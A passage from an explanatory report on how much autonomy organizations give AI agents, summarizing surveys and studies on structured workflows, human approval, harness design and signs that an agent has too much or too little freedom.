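The most detailed evidence on practice comes from Pan and colleagues, who interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use and surveyed people responsible for 86 such systems between April and November 2025. Sixteen of the 20 teams used structured workflows. For example, one system that helps doctors get approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model decides how to carry out each step but can't change the sequence. Only one team let an agent explore without such constraints, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict automatic checks.

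In the survey, 68% of the agents ran fewer than ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. The teams said they had given up some capability in order to keep control.

These choices are consistent with the decision rule, but they don't show that the teams had calculated anything. Only 39% of the surveyed systems had been compared with existing software or human work, so most teams probably didn't know how much they gained from using an agent. The participants also came largely from the researchers' professional networks.

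Later studies show more use of agents, but still with close supervision:

- Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues interviewed people at 12 companies. The most advanced system in production was an assistant at seven of them, an agent for a limited task at four, and a workflow of several agents at one.
- Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) surveyed 1,100 people in April. The share using agents at work had risen from 31% to 59% since the previous year's survey, but 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own.
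- Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports a survey of 140 VentureBeat readers in August. Among organizations with autonomous agents, 56% allowed some changes to live systems without human review or were building towards it, compared with 75% in July. The share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%. Each survey had a different, self-selected group of respondents, so some of this change may not be real.

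None of these studies included Pan and colleagues' question about fixed sequences of steps, so it is unclear whether structured workflows are still as dominant.

Records of actual use show that people give an agent more freedom as they get used to it. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every step to watching for trouble. Anthropic believes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The data on success at difficult tasks support this, but there is no rate of serious failures, which a designer would need to know before removing the approvals.

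*RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes a middle design in use at the technology company Tencent, where the system helps to run the recommendation software of three businesses. Its design principle is "autonomy at decision points, not over pipelines". The system ran for 78 days, but the reported time savings are based partly on what the developers remembered, and the procedure for human approval was tested only in a 16-run pilot.

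Other organizations give agents authority without much control over them. The consultancy EY surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders, and 41% said that agents could make or approve important business decisions (EconoTimes, *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*). Only 6% had ways to monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. EY also reports that 99% of the organizations had at least one problem or near miss in the past year that required someone to step in. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports similar doubts about controls from a separate survey of 3,600 decision-makers.

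*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examined public workflows built with the automation tool n8n and found explicit human approval in only a small fraction. A workflow with set steps and harmless actions may not need approval, but the finding shows that choosing a workflow doesn't guarantee human oversight.

### Does hand-built structure last?

Some engineers expect fixed structure to become obsolete as models improve. They often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, which argues that general methods using growing computing power eventually do better than methods with built-in human knowledge. On this view, a team that writes a workflow today will soon have to throw it away.

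The strongest recent evidence for this view comes from *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, which finds that strong models no longer need a hand-designed search procedure for machine-learning engineering. In 17 pairings of a harness with a model, none of the four elaborate harnesses was clearly better than a plain coding agent with the same model, hardware and time limit. Letting the model run code and read files made by far the biggest difference, and further structure added no reliable improvement. This may be because the agent, according to records of the runs, already alternated between trying new ideas and refining old ones, as several of the harnesses force a model to do.

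Software repair shows a similar trend. In the scores that Guo and colleagues collected, the best and worst harnesses were 20 points apart with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only about 4 points apart with Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The Opus range covers only three harnesses, none of them a fixed pipeline, so it probably exaggerates the trend.

Parts of a harness can become useless within months. An engineer at Anthropic built a system in which one agent planned an application, another wrote it and a third tested it. With Claude Opus 4.5, the writing agent had to work on one feature at a time. When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed this restriction because the new model could stay on track without it. The testing agent became unnecessary for easier applications but still found real problems in difficult ones. The planning agent remained generally useful because without it the model built applications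 with fewer features.

There is also evidence that some structure still helps. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that a small change to a general agent's harness raised its average scores on two sets of puzzles but had little effect on command-line tasks. The paper acknowledges that better models often matter more than better harnesses, but concludes that this doesn't show that harnesses will become irrelevant.

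Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, give a theoretical reason why a model may need outside structure. They consider how to find whether there is a route between two points in a network. With a scaffold, each model call only has to say whether one point leads directly to another, while ordinary code keeps a list of the points reached so far and extends it until it finds the destination or runs out of points. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a model of fixed depth that writes only a short chain of reasoning can't solve every such problem by itself, no matter how much it is trained.

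Their experimental results are consistent with the proof. On competition mathematics, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 43.6% accuracy in a harness that called it 85 times. When they trained the same model on records of those runs and let it answer in one pass, its accuracy levelled off near 36%. A model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap.

This shows that a harness can add abilities that training can't put into a model of the same size. But people who expect structure to disappear could still be right, because the next model may be large enough to do without the harness. An open-ended agent, which isn't limited to one short answer, could also write and run the search program itself.

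The decision rule supports a better reply. Some structure makes up for what a model can't do, so it raises *g*, and a better model can make it unnecessary. Other structure limits what can go wrong, so it lowers *r*, *L* or *V*. A backup rule is useful even with an excellent model, because the designer still has to show that data loss is rare, and the rule makes this much easier. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It recommends removing parts that only compensate for old weaknesses, and putting hard-to-reverse actions into separate tools so that software can prompt a user to confirm them.

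The same article describes an experimental mode of Claude Code in which a second model judges whether each command is safe, which can replace some special-purpose tools. Anthropic recommends this mode only for tasks where the user trusts the general direction of the work. The formula then has to include an estimate of the second model's own failure rate.

### Signs of a wrong choice

A design may turn out to have too little freedom or too much, and records of its use often show which. According to *Harness as a Language* (2026), workflows designed by hand do well in many situations but become rigid when the assumptions behind them fail. Too much freedom may first appear as extra work for reviewers. Two of the people interviewed by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues said that, for complex or unusual tasks, writing the code from scratch was faster than checking and debugging the model's code.

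| What the team notices | Probable problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The script often has no branch for a case and passes it to a person | Too little freedom | Run an agent on those cases only |
| Programmers keep adding branches, and each one handles only a few cases | Too little freedom | Replace the rarest branches with one decision by a model |
| Reviewers approve almost every action unchanged | Too little freedom, or careless reviewers | Insert some known bad actions and see whether reviewers stop them |
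| The agent takes the same steps in nearly every run | Too much freedom | Write those steps as a script |
| Checking the agent's work takes longer than doing it by hand | Too much freedom | Give the agent a smaller task with an automatic check |
| The agent passes its tests but fails with customers | Too much freedom, or unrealistic tests | Add the failed cases to the tests and require approval in the meantime |

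In the survey that Plumb reports, 61% of the organizations that tested AI systems before release had, within the past year, seen at least one system pass its tests and then fail with customers.

A team should also repeat the decision whenever one of the numbers behind it changes substantially. A new model can change the success rate, running cost and failure rate together, sometimes for the worse. Pan and colleagues describe a team that kept an old model running beside its replacement because the new one broke existing workflows. A new tool or permission may hardly affect the gain but greatly increase the possible loss. A large rise in volume can justify verification that was too expensive before. After a serious failure or near miss, the team should recalculate immediately, because the failure rate may be higher than the team assumed.

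When a better model arrives, removing one part of the structure at a time is safest. The Anthropic engineer first cut the application-building system back drastically, but it worked less well and the engineer couldn't tell which of the missing parts had mattered. Removing parts one by one made this clear. But removing a part that prevents rare failures, such as the online shop's backup check, will hardly change the average score, so the designer has to test for those failures deliberately.
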